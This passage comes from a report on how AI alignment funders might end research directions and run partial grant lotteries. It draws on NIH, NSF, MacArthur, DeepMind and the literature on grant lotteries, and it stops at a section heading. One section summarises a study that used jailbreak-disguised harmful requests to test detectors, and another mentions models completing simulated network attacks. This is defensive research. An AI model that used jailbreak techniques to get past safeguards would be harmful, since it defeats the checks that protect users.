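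Besides the notice, the network had the advantages of serving patients and being able to cite a number that anyone would understand. A group that studies how to supervise AI systems has neither. Even so, the comparison with the interdisciplinary centres suggests that a funder should name a possible successor while a direction still has several years left, and should be wary of strict time limits on work that nobody else is set up to fund.

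#### How the fund closes programmes now

The Common Fund's budget request, *Congressional Justification FY 2027*, shows the limit in operation. Seven of the 23 programmes it lists would receive nothing that year, one of them because Congress moved it elsewhere in NIH. The request includes $51 million for new initiatives, about a tenth of the total. The fund decides on many programmes in two stages, as these examples show.

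| Programme | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Plan for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge to Artificial Intelligence (data for medical AI) | $55.0 million | $1.3 million | $13.8 million | Start the second stage |
| Cellular Senescence Network (cells that stop dividing) | $38.8 million | $7.9 million | $66.6 million | Start the second stage |
| Somatic Mosaicism (genetic variation within one body) | $30.6 million | $68.7 million | $0.4 million | Close the first stage |
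| Molecular Transducers of Physical Activity | $15.2 million | $1.5 million | $0.3 million | Close the programme |

These are budgets for the year NIH commits the money, but the work is spread more evenly over time. NIH sometimes pays for several years in advance, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that laboratories are idle.

NIH's leaders will review the results of the Somatic Mosaicism programme's first stage before they decide whether to start a second in 2028. The programme therefore ends by default, and anyone who wants a second stage has to make a case for it. An alignment funder could copy this but would want to decide earlier, because a nonprofit that pays salaries month by month can't easily wait a year for an answer.

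The fund seems not to have applied the limit to its awards for high-risk research, which date from 2004 and make up $210 million, or 41%, of the 2027 request. These awards support scientists with unusual ideas in any area of medicine, so they don't commit NIH to a topic that might stop being productive. An alignment funder could similarly set end dates for topics but not for its open competition.

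### Universities, foundations and a planned exit

The US National Science Foundation funds its Engineering Research Centers, university centres that work closely with companies, for up to ten years and reduces its payments towards the end. Most centres that have "graduated", the foundation's term for reaching the end of this support, have continued with money from universities and industry, but they have tended to shift towards shorter-term research and cut their education programmes. Survival can therefore overstate success, because a centre can stay open after dropping the work the public money was meant to support. Alignment groups that turned to AI companies for funding would face similar pressure to work on whatever those companies needed next.

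The Howard Hughes Medical Institute set a longer term at its Janelia Research Campus, where it plans for each research area to last about 15 years. The first such area, on how brains produce cognition, began in 2017, so none has reached its planned end. A 15-year term makes sense for a campus that builds laboratories and develops new microscopes, but most alignment topics have existed for less time than that.

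The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear policy is a closer parallel to alignment, because MacArthur was the largest private funder in a small field. After an outside evaluation of its strategy, the foundation announced in 2021 that it would leave, and it made final grants over about two years. Those grants gave organisations time to adjust, but newer donors appear to have replaced only part of the money. An alignment topic that depended on Coefficient Giving could face the same shortfall, even if grantees had plenty of notice.

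Open Philanthropy tried to solve this problem in 2021 by moving its criminal justice reform programme into a new organisation, Just Impact, led by the programme's own manager. It gave Just Impact $50 million for about three and a half years. The spin-out kept the staff's knowledge and relationships together and let them look for other donors. It also cost about $14 million a year after the decision to leave, so a spin-out is an expensive way to end a direction. It suits cases like this one, where the funder has found work it considers better but doesn't think the old work has failed.

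### Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders

A team can also end a direction without a set date. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, the networks used for sparse coding, and publicly released a large set of them in July 2024. In March 2025 it announced that it was giving basic research on them lower priority.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) explain the decision in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts, so researchers can't check directly whether an autoencoder has found them. The team reasoned that if the method was ever going to serve ambitious purposes, it should already allow something useful that simpler methods don't. They looked for a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful requests. Some of the requests were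 disguised with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) that were absent from the detector's training data.

The simpler method was a linear probe, a basic classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. It was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that relied on a single concept from an autoencoder couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 concepts could, but did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

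The autoencoders did help by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a detector could have exploited. This complicated the comparison, because the team corrected the difference before the test and so may have helped the linear probe. The team thought it could probably have found the problem by other means, given more time.

This experiment alone wouldn't have made the team change course. Other researchers had reported disappointing results from using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders at several tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising, including spotting poor-quality data. Two of that paper's five authors also signed the DeepMind post, so the two results are not fully independent.

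A companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that the researchers wanted autoencoders to win and repeatedly found encouraging results, which disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. A grantee who has to show only that a method "works" can stop at the encouraging result, so the funder should have someone else choose and tune the alternative that the grantee's method has to beat.

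DeepMind's decision was closer to shrinking the direction than to ending it. Smith and colleagues kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring odd behaviour in models, and listed two things that might lead them to resume the work: a particularly important and tractable research question, or real progress on the method's main flaws. They also admitted that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. An outside review panel would have had the same difficulty and known less about the details.

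Most of the researchers moved to a related approach. Six of the post's eight authors later signed *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists it under an approach that applies light tools, such as probes, to concrete safety problems, and estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work this way.

A funder can't count on its grantees to behave like this. The DeepMind researchers could change topics within the same company, whereas someone whose only grant is for sparse autoencoders may lose their salary if they publish a negative result just before a renewal. A funder could reduce that risk by promising that anyone who reports a well-supported negative result may spend the rest of the grant on another topic. This would cost no more than the original grant and might produce the evidence the review needs.

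### How alignment directions fade

Few alignment directions have ended as clearly as a Common Fund programme. The July 2026 database of the field's history distinguishes rising directions from those absorbed into the mainstream and those that have faded, and its author concludes that directions rarely die.

Reward modelling is the clearest case of absorption. Researchers train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions to train another. The database has no separate milestone for reward modelling after 2017. The idea became part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies adopted as a standard way to train chatbots. Preprints on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

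A funder that set a ten-year term for reward modelling in 2017 would, by 2023, have been paying for work that companies were doing on a far larger scale. A review that year could have left the main topic to those companies and kept a small budget for studying where the method fails, since companies that rely on it may have less reason to publicise its failures. The funder's criteria should allow an ending like this to count as a success, because if every ending counts as a failure, staff will defend a direction long after others have started paying for it.

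By contrast, according to the database's author, donors lost interest in agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised intelligent agents) once work on large neural networks seemed to matter most. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the direction began, moved from technical research to communications and policy. Nobody had solved the main problems in agent foundations or shown that they couldn't be solved.

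The evidence that directions rarely die is weaker than it seems. The database's author names two directions that were absorbed, reward modelling and value learning, and two that faded, which doesn't show that absorption is more common. A direction also counts as alive if researchers still post a handful of preprints a year that match its keywords, which is a low bar. A funder could reasonably treat a topic with three papers and no new students as effectively dead.

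Institutional decisions can also end a direction much faster than changes in ideas do. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to its Superalignment team, which worked on supervising AI systems more capable than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and other groups took up parts of the work. A published term would have helped the team's researchers plan, but only if OpenAI had kept to it.

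### Fixed dates or triggers

A funder can review a direction on a fixed date or after an event such as an important result. Fixed dates give grantees notice and are hard to dispute, but they take no account of what researchers have learned. Suppose a funder had opened a three-year programme on sparse autoencoders in July 2024, when DeepMind released a set of them. DeepMind published negative results eight months later, and the programme would have run for another 28 months. A clause requiring an early review if autoencoders did worse than a linear probe on an agreed task would have moved the review to 2025.

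A sunset clause tied to a test works only if someone runs the test. Grantees may choose easier tasks or delay the comparison, and a single poor result can be misleading, as the DeepMind team recognised when it declined to act on its own experiment alone. The funder could require failures on two of three agreed tasks before the clause takes effect, and pay an outside group to run the tests.

New AI models arrive too often for each one to justify a review, even though a new model can make a safety method obsolete or suddenly useful. The UK AI Security Institute reported that on 13 April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same 17 days later. A clause requiring a review after every leading model would have started two reviews within three weeks, before reviewers could have learned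 anything about either model.

Tying the review to a change that matters for the topic would be better. For research on monitoring the reasoning that models write out, the change might be a leading developer's decision to stop having its models produce readable reasoning. For a method of supervising AI systems with human judges, it might be the judges doing no better than chance on an agreed set of tasks. Most new models won't cause either change, and both can happen without a new model.

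The literature also changes quickly. The July database counts 890 safety preprints in 2023 and 3,813 in 2025. If those counts are roughly right, yearly output more than quadrupled in two years, and reviewers who last read widely in the field at the start of a two-year term would be badly out of date by the end. This favours reviewing a direction every two or three years rather than every five or ten, at least for experimental work.

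A funder can combine set dates with triggers. It could guarantee each direction 18 months of funding, review it after three years, and allow at most one early review in between. A trigger should only start a review, never stop payments by itself. Grantees then keep most of the security of a fixed term, and a bad enough result can still prompt a review before the three years are up.

### Theory that always looks unfinished

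Regular reviews may be unfair to slow theoretical work, which can look unfinished for decades before it turns out to matter. At a yearly review, theorists may have only a more precise version of their original question to show, while experimental groups can present new results. Much of mathematics would have failed DeepMind's test of whether a method could already do something useful.

Agent foundations is some evidence for the objection, since it lost support without anyone refuting it. But donors may also have been right that more money would do more good elsewhere, even if the direction wasn't wrong.

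Reviewers can learn more by asking whether anyone outside the group has used one of its results than by asking whether the work is finished. Suppose a theoretical direction has a 0.6 chance of still being productive and so deserving funding, and that after five years 90% of productive theories and all exhausted ones look unfinished. Finding the theory unfinished lowers the chance only to 0.57, so the reviewers learn almost nothing. But if 60% of productive theories and 10% of exhausted ones have had a result used by outsiders, finding such a use raises the chance to 0.90, and finding none lowers it to 0.40.

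The default rule is also less harsh on theory than the objection suggests. A few theorists cost much less than a team that trains large models, so continuing a spent direction is cheap. Ending a good one may do more harm, because few people can do the work and they may not come back. If ending a good direction is five times as bad as continuing a spent one, expiry becomes the better default only when p falls below one-sixth. A theoretical direction that failed the test above would have a p well above that, so the funder should give it a scheduled review with a long interval.

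But this reasoning can protect a theory forever, because no review will end a direction if being unfinished never counts against it and continuing always looks cheap. A funder could shrink the budget at each review unless outsiders have used the work, until it supports only one or two people. Or it could stop funding the theory as a direction and let theorists apply to an open competition, as scientists do for the Common Fund's high-risk awards. Their funding would then depend on their next idea, and the funder wouldn't have to decide whether the subject was finished.

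## Running a lottery among qualified proposals

In an open competition, a funder still has to choose among proposals that reviewers can barely tell apart, and a partial lottery makes that choice at random. Designs differ in how many proposals enter the draw and whether they all have the same odds.

### A draw above a threshold

In the simplest design, reviewers check proposals against a minimum standard without ranking them. Staff reject those that fail, and a draw among the rest picks winners until the money runs out. New Zealand's Health Research Council asked reviewers two yes-or-no questions: whether the research could be transformative, and whether the proposal was exploratory but viable. According to *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment*, a proposal entered the draw if most reviewers answered yes to both.

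The Volkswagen Foundation, Germany's largest private research funder, first filters out weak proposals, according to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*. A panel then picks the strongest to receive half the money, and a draw among the remaining proposals decides who gets the other half.

### A draw around the funding line

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance only where its reviewers' scores can't settle the matter. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out the method:

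1. Panel members score each proposal from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding).
2. A statistical model estimates each proposal's quality, correcting for members who score more strictly or generously than their colleagues.
3. From these estimates, the model calculates each proposal's expected rank and a range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank.
4. Staff place a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal the budget covers.
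5. The foundation funds proposals whose whole range is better than the line, rejects those whose whole range is worse, and draws lots among the rest.

A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each competitor is at least as good. If a proposal has a 10% chance of being worse than one competitor and is certainly better than the others, its expected rank is 1.1.

Suppose ten proposals with the invented scores below compete for four awards. The first design has a minimum score of 3.5. The second has a funding line at 4.3, the expected rank of D, the fourth-best proposal.

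| Proposal | Average score | Expected rank | 50% range | Odds in a draw above 3.5 | Odds in a draw around the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| B | 5.2 | 2.0 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| C | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3–5 | 50% | 50% |
| D | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3–5 | 50% | 50% |
| E | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4–6 | 50% | 50% |
| F | 4.4 | 5.3 | 4–6 | 50% | 50% |
| G | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7–8 | 50% | 0% |
| H | 3.8 | 7.7 | 7–8 | 50% | 0% |
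| I | 3.2 | 9.1 | 9 | 0% | 0% |
| J | 2.9 | 9.8 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

In two of every seven draws above the threshold, H wins and A loses. The winners' average score would be 4.60, compared with 4.98 in the Swiss design and 5.03 if the funder took the top four. How much this matters depends on how reliable the scores are.

The Swiss design may not need a draw. When Heyard and colleagues applied it to junior fellowship applications from February 2020, three of the five panels had a clear gap at the funding line. In each of the other two, four proposals would have entered a draw for two places. The foundation's choice of a 50% range was political, because lotteries are controversial and a wider range would have put more proposals in the draw.

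### Working from intervals of quality

The reasoning behind the Swiss method has a problem. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) proved that if a funder fully trusts its statistical model, it can always choose winners of at least equal expected quality without a draw. A draw might still save panels time or seem fairer.

They therefore designed a method, called MERIT, for funders that don't trust any model to put probabilities on quality:

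1. The funder gives each proposal an interval of plausible quality, for example from its lowest to its highest review score.
2. If one proposal's whole interval lies above another's, the funder treats the first as clearly better. If the intervals overlap, either could be better.
3. An algorithm looks at every ranking that fits these comparisons. It chooses the odds that would fund the most top proposals, on average, if the least favourable of those rankings were true.
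4. The algorithm then moves probability from clearly weaker proposals to clearly stronger ones, until in each such pair the stronger is certain to win or the weaker is certain to lose.
5. A single random number selects a set of winners with these odds.

In symbols, step 3 chooses probabilities p, which add up to the number of awards k, to maximise

min over σ of Σ pᵢ · 1[σ(i) ≤ k],

where σ is a possible ranking and the bracket equals 1 if σ puts proposal i in the top k. With one award and two overlapping proposals, a funder that picks the higher score could be wrong, so its worst case is zero top proposals. A coin toss finds the better one half the time, whichever it is.

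If the funder used the 50% ranges in the table as its intervals, MERIT would give the same odds as the Swiss method, because C, D, E and F all overlap with one another. The two methods also gave similar results on real Swiss data. Among 353 project proposals from 2020, the Swiss rule would have funded 99 outright and drawn seven winners from 13 others, while MERIT would have drawn six from 12. The methods differ more when the intervals overlap in more complicated ways. In one test on conference papers, MERIT's odds within the draw ranged from 16% to 83%, while the Swiss rule gave every paper in the draw the same chance.

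Under both methods, adding an award can also lower some proposals' chances. On the 2020 data, some proposals' chances under the Swiss rule fell from 75% to 52% when the number of awards rose from 89 to 90. Goldberg and colleagues showed that no method can always avoid this and also be optimal in their worst-case sense. They concede that MERIT is harder to explain than a single threshold. It also assumes that every proposal asks for the same amount.

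### A lottery without sharp edges

Another problem with drawing lots around a line is that a tiny change in a score can move a proposal into or out of the draw. In the example, if one reviewer's change of mind brought G's range up to the line, G's odds would rise from zero to 40%, and the odds of C, D, E and F would fall from 50% to 40%. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) found in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* that changing one review by one point could shift a paper's odds by more than 30 percentage points in conference data, under either the Swiss rule or MERIT.

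Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, raises a proposal's chance of funding in a straight line with its score. The funder averages each proposal's review scores, multiplies the average by a chosen slope w, and adds a constant b that is the same for every proposal. The result is the proposal's probability of funding, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. A computer finds the b that makes these probabilities add up to the number of awards.

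With a slope of 0.5 per point, b must be −1.8 for the ten proposals. A's chance of winning is then 0.5 × 5.6 − 1.8 = 1, so it is certain to win. B has an 80% chance, C 55%, D 50%, E 45%, F 40%, G 20% and H 10%, while I and J have no chance. The winners' average score would be 4.90, slightly below the Swiss design's.

If each proposal has five reviews and one reviewer gives G an extra point, G's average rises by 0.2 and its odds go from 20% to about 29%. A, B, C, D, E, F and H each lose just over one percentage point. In general, a one-point change in one of r reviews can move all the odds by a combined total of at most 2w/r, which is 20 percentage points here.

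In return, the funder has to accept that H will occasionally win when B loses, which MERIT would rule out if B were clearly better by its criteria. Goldberg and colleagues describe ways to combine the two guarantees by relaxing one of them. The smooth lottery also assumes that a point means roughly the same thing across the scale, whereas MERIT uses only the order of the intervals. The smooth lottery's designers tested it on existing review scores, so nobody yet knows whether panels would argue less or applicants would accept it.

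### Does a lottery change which topics win?

On average, a plain draw reproduces the mix of topics among the qualified proposals. Suppose 60 proposals qualify for 15 awards, 40 of them on interpretability, 12 on scalable oversight and eight on theory. Each has a 25% chance, so the average result is ten awards for interpretability, three for oversight and two for theory. A single draw can differ a good deal from that average, and about one in 12 would give theory no awards.

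The lottery can still produce a different result from ranking. If reviewers tend to give interpretability a little extra credit, interpretability proposals might take 13 of the top 15 places, and a draw would reduce that to about ten. But the draw can't correct a preference that affected who applied or who qualified. If the minimum standard requires promising early experiments, most of the theory proposals will be rejected before the draw.

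The funder can steer money towards neglected topics by combining the draw with a spending cap. If it allows at most six awards for interpretability, it draws six winners from the 40 interpretability proposals and nine from the other 20.

| | Qualified | Average awards, plain draw | Odds, plain draw | Average awards, capped draw | Odds, capped draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 40 | 10 | 25% | 6 | 15% |
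| Scalable oversight | 12 | 3 | 25% | 5.4 | 45% |
| Theory | 8 | 2 | 25% | 3.6 | 45% |

The capped draw roughly doubles the awards for oversight without anyone having to argue that a particular interpretability proposal is worse than a particular oversight one. It doesn't distinguish between oversight and theory, so a funder that wants a guaranteed number of theory awards needs a set-aside or a third draw.

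### Are unequal odds fair?

An interpretability researcher could reasonably complain that their proposal has a third of the chance of being funded that another proposal has after passing the same test. The complaint is strongest if the funder announces the cap after applications close, because by then the researcher can't choose another topic or funder.

The funder can defend this cap, like any other, by saying that an extra interpretability project may partly repeat work it already supports. But taken literally, that argument would justify giving all 15 awards to the other topics, with odds of 75% for them and zero for interpretability. Six interpretability awards make sense if the value of additional projects declines gradually, so the first few are worth as much as projects on other topics.

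Any cap creates this inequality, but a funder that holds a lottery can publish the odds, which applicants never learn in an ordinary competition. Publishing them makes the policy easier to challenge, which doesn't seem to me to be a drawback for a public funder.

Publishing the odds also shows applicants how much they could gain by relabelling their work. If 16 of the 40 interpretability teams passed their projects off as oversight, 24 proposals would compete for the six interpretability awards and 36 for the nine oversight awards, so everyone's odds would be 25% again. The relabelled projects would win four awards on average, so interpretability would still receive ten in all, as it would with no cap. A capped draw therefore works only if staff, not applicants, assign the topics.

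### Avin's simulation

A more ambitious argument for lotteries is that they help a field explore. Avin tested this in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019) with a computer model of a grid, where each square is a possible project and neighbouring squares are similar projects. The height of a square is the value of its results. Scientists start on random squares and work on grants of two to seven years. When a grant ends, they propose to move to the best square next to them and compete for money with newcomers, who also start on random squares.

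The landscape changes as they work. A finished project uses up the value of its square. A major discovery also reduces the value of similar projects and creates a new hill somewhere else.

Avin simulated 50 years of funding under several ways of choosing among the candidates. Peer review funds the most valuable projects within two squares of earlier work and rejects everything further away, because reviewers can't judge it. The lottery draws from all candidates, with no minimum standard. A mixed system that Avin calls triage spends half the money on the best familiar projects and distributes the other half by lottery among unfamiliar ones.

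On grids of 100 by 100 squares or more, the lottery produced more valuable results than peer review. With all the changes to the landscape switched on, the lottery and triage did about as well on large grids as an imaginary funder who knew every project's true value. Peer review improved when reviewers could see further, but the lottery still beat it when they could see two or three squares, and triage still beat it when they could see four or five.

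The lottery's success depends heavily on where newcomers start. They are spread evenly over the grid, so a random draw funds some who are in neglected areas. Avin acknowledges that this even spread is probably unrealistic, since training and social networks influence what people propose. If two-thirds of new alignment researchers proposed interpretability work, about two-thirds of a lottery's awards to newcomers would go to interpretability.

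The model also exaggerates reviewers' bias against unfamiliar proposals by having them fund none. Avin based this bias on an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which scores fell steeply once more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature, but real reviewers don't reject every such proposal. In addition, all the scientists in the model are equally able and every project succeeds, so the lottery never wastes money on someone who can't do the work. Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model. For an alignment funder, the model mainly supports reserving some money for unfamiliar proposals and holding a draw among those that pass a basic check.

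### Entry rules

Whoever sets the threshold for entry influences who gets funded more than the draw does. Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, suggests panels of people who do the same kind of research, since they know what skills it takes. He also suggests making the entry criteria public and offering more than one way to qualify. An alignment funder could accept either publications or working code, so that able newcomers aren't shut out.

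Avin discusses Barbara Goodwin's argument that any rejected candidate's score might be wrong, so all candidates should enter a draw weighted by score. Goodwin favours lotteries on grounds of justice, and Avin finds her argument more persuasive for schools, where fairness is part of the purpose, than for research grants. For practical reasons, he prefers a draw among borderline cases, but he would favour a full lottery if its winners turned out to do equally good work.

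A panel can rate a favourite proposal highly enough that it is funded without a draw. Heyard and colleagues also let the foundation decide whether to hold a draw at all, which gives a panel a second way to avoid one. The funder can prevent the second by setting the rule for when to hold a draw before anyone sees which proposals it would include.

The foundation tells applicants in advance that it may select at random, and it draws slips of paper from a glass jar in public. A funder that uses a computer could publish the program and a list of entries beforehand, with codes in place of names so that the losers aren't identified. It could then take its random number from an outside source, such as a national lottery draw on a date set in advance, so that anyone could repeat the calculation.

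If grants vary in size as much as the Alignment Project's, a few large winners in a single draw could use up most of the budget. Separate draws for small and large grants would avoid this.

#### Repeat and duplicate applications

A team can improve its odds in a lottery by entering more proposals. In the example with 60 qualified proposals, entering two versions of the same project raises a team's chance of at least one award from 25% to 44%. To limit this advantage, the funder can allow one entry per lead researcher and treat closely related proposals from one group as a single entry.

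Proposals that lose the lottery have already passed the quality check, so letting them re-enter the next one without a new review saves everyone work. But if all 45 losing proposals joined 60 new ones, each proposal's odds of winning would fall from 25% to 14%, and they would keep falling as the queue grew. One automatic re-entry is a reasonable limit. After that, the applicant should have to submit an updated proposal.

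#### Floods of AI-written proposals

Writing a proposal used to take enough effort to discourage casual applicants. New proposals to Australia's medical research council took an average of 38 working days in 2012, according to a survey that Avin cites. Language models can now produce a plausible draft in minutes. Many mediocre proposals would mostly waste reviewers' time in a ranked competition, but in a lottery above a quality threshold, any that pass review have the same chance as the best proposal in the pool. If sixty mediocre proposals passed, the genuine applicants' odds in the example would fall from 25% to 12.5%.

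It makes more sense to check whether a team can do the work than to try to detect AI-written text, because good researchers also use AI to write. The funder can, for example, ask for earlier results and hold a short interview. To save time, it can run the lottery first, putting all the applications in a random order and interviewing down the list until 15 teams pass. If half of 120 applications are genuine, this takes about 30 interviews instead of 120.

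Avin suggests another kind of barrier, where applicants earn their entry through useful work such as mentoring young researchers. This would put off people who send proposals in bulk, but also researchers with little spare time, so the task should be small.

### What alignment funders do instead

No alignment funder seems to have used a lottery to choose among research proposals. In the Alignment Project's first round, the UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. A draw among the shortlisted proposals would have given each a 59% chance of funding, but it would have saved little work because applicants had already written full proposals. A draw at the earlier stage, where the institute turned away about seven in eight applications, could have saved more.

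A lottery is useful only when a funder has more good proposals than it can fund. The budget for Coefficient Giving's 2025 call was flexible, so a proposal that met its bar might not have had to compete for a place.

According to its undated page *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI instead considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has limited capacity to evaluate applications. It planned to open public calls later. FAR.AI, which also does research, funds the programme with a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

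Nomination saves more of the funder's time than a lottery does, since most potential applicants never apply. But it shifts selection to the nominators, who can suggest only people they know. Three of the four grants on FAR.AI's page are for finding or fixing weaknesses that attackers could exploit. That may reflect the nominators' contacts or what FAR.AI wanted, and four grants are too few to tell. A funder that uses nominations could ask for more than it can pay for and draw lots among those that pass a brief check. This would limit the influence of the funder's preferences, but not of the nominators'.

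A donor lottery draws among donors rather than proposals. Several donors pool their money, and a draw picks one of them to decide where all of it goes, with odds in proportion to what each put in. If ten people contribute $10,000 each, every one of them has a 10% chance of directing $100,000. Only the winner has to investigate grants, and the larger sum justifies doing it thoroughly. A donor lottery can concentrate funding on one topic, whereas a draw among proposals can spread it across several. If seven of the ten donors would give everything to interpretability, there is a 70% chance that the whole pool goes there and a 30% chance that interpretability gets none of it.

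## What trials and studies of grant lotteries show

A funder loses little by drawing lots among good proposals if reviewers can't tell which of them are best. Several studies have measured how well reviewers can tell, and a few funders have reported what happened when they replaced part of their ranking with a draw.

### How well reviewers can rank proposals

In 2011, Graves and colleagues examined how much winning an Australian grant depended on who reviewed the proposal. They redrew reviewers' scores at random many times and checked which proposals would have won each time. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that 59% of the 620 funded grants lost in some of the draws. The other 41%, or 9% of all 2,705 applications, won every time. These figures can make review look more random than it is, because a grant that lost once in a hundred draws counts the same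 as one that lost in half of them.

*To Apply or Not to Apply* cites a large study that put the reliability of grant reviews between 0.15 and 0.2, on a scale where 0 means reviewers agree no more than by chance and 1 means they agree completely. If one review has reliability r, the average of n independent reviews has reliability nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.2, three reviews reach 0.43 and twelve reach 0.75. A funder can therefore get a steadier ranking by paying for more reviews, but alignment has few experts available to do them.

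Reviewers could also agree and still be wrong about which projects will succeed. A study of 6,873 grants from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested whether review scores predicted which grants would lead to a paper among the most cited tenth. Wang reports the result as an area under the curve of 0.52. If you compare a grant that led to such a paper with one that didn't, the first had the better score about 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

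The institute had already turned down the weaker applications, so the study can't show whether reviewers recognise bad proposals. But a lottery among good proposals replaces only the finer distinctions, and the scores were nearly useless for making those. When a US stimulus law gave the institute extra money, it funded 165 grants that had ranked too low to be funded otherwise. Their citation impact per dollar did not differ significantly from that of 458 grants ranked above the cutoff, though the comparison is less exact because the extra grants were smaller and shorter. Results elsewhere are mixed. At one funder of biological research, scores correlated moderately with later citations.

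### Rejected papers at a machine-learning conference

Studies of funders rarely cover rejected proposals, because most of the rejected research is never done. Wang avoided this problem by using papers submitted to ICLR, one of the three conferences in the tracker of safety papers. ICLR also publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers, and many of them are later cited. Of the available data, these are the closest to alignment research.

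Wang mainly wanted to test the golden ticket, a rule that lets one reviewer push through a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Wang took 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, and asked which ones it should have accepted if it had had a few more places. Wang ranked each year's rejected papers in several ways, selected the top ones, and compared their citations over two years with the expected result of a random draw from the same pool. The table shows how many percentile points higher the selected papers ranked among all of that year's submissions.

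| Extra places, as a share of accepted papers | Ranking by mean score | Ranking by highest single score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +10.7 | +9.2 |
| 2% | +8.3 | +8.2 |
| 5% | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| 10% | +6.6 | +5.6 |

Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than the lottery once Wang adjusted for the mean score.

Ranking has a real but modest advantage over random selection. With 10% more places, the 95% interval for the gain from choosing by mean score is 4.1 to 8.7 points. A gain of 6.6 points implies that a paper chosen by mean score would be cited more than a randomly drawn one about 57% of the time.

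Wang also tested the lottery under harder conditions than most funders would. The draw included all rejected papers, even hopeless ones, while a funder usually draws from proposals that have passed a quality check. A ranking can add less when the proposals in the draw are closer in quality. Scores may have been informative even near the acceptance threshold, since the gain was largest for the papers closest to it, but that result rests on only about 70 papers.

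Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and Wang could find a citation record for only 70% of the rejected papers. Under three assumptions about the rest, the gain with 10% more places ranged from 5.1 to 9.9 points. Papers on crowded topics also have more potential citers, so if reviewers prefer popular topics, their scores will predict citations partly for that reason. For a funder that wants to support neglected topics, predicting citations in this way isn't evidence of good judgement.

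Scores may predict less in a grant competition than they did at ICLR, because reviewers of a proposal have to guess at results that reviewers of a finished paper can check. Overall, the evidence supports using scores to remove weak proposals and fund any that are far better than the others, then choosing among the rest by lottery.

### Why competitions can waste research time

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, examined the research that applicants give up to write proposals. In their model, each researcher has a project of value v and decides how strong a proposal to write. Stronger proposals take more work, but a good project makes the work easier. The researcher chooses the strength x that maximises

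(v₀ + v) · η(x) − (1 − k) · c(v, x),

where η(x) is the chance of funding and c is the value of the research lost to writing. Writing also sharpens ideas, which recovers a share k of that loss. The remaining term, v₀, is what the researcher gains privately from a grant, such as prestige or promotion.

Suppose reviewers judge proposals perfectly. Everyone with a good enough project then writes to the same standard and wins, and everyone else doesn't apply. Competition raises the standard until the weakest winner gains nothing by applying. If the funder makes fewer awards, the weakest winner has a better project and is willing to work harder for the grant, so all the winners have to meet a higher standard. When only one of many applicants can win, the effort of applying uses up the whole value of the grant.

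A lottery reduces the reward for passing review. If a funder lets 45 of 100 proposals qualify but pays for only 15, qualifying is worth a third of a grant, so researchers put in a third of the effort they would if all 45 were funded. The table uses Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative values, with perfect reviewers and no private benefit. The best possible project is worth 1.

| How the funder chooses | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to writing, per award | Net gain per award |
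|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 45 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Fund the top 15 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Draw 15 from the top 45 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The lottery funds weaker projects than the competition for 15 awards, but its net gain per award is more than 50% higher. If a grant also brought prestige worth 0.25, the competition would lose 0.85 to proposal writing for every 0.81 of research it funded, a net loss. The lottery would lose 0.58 for every 0.66, still a net gain.

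Gross and Bergstrom didn't fit these values to data, so the table shows only that the effect can be large. Imprecise reviewers reduce the waste in a competition, because extra polish improves an applicant's chances less. Researchers can also reuse a rejected proposal, which matters in alignment because the same project may suit several funders.

The model does explain why simpler forms may not save time. If researchers' effort depends on how much the grant is worth and how many people want it, a shorter form only changes where that effort goes. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application, and researchers spent more time on it than before.

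### Which funders draw lots

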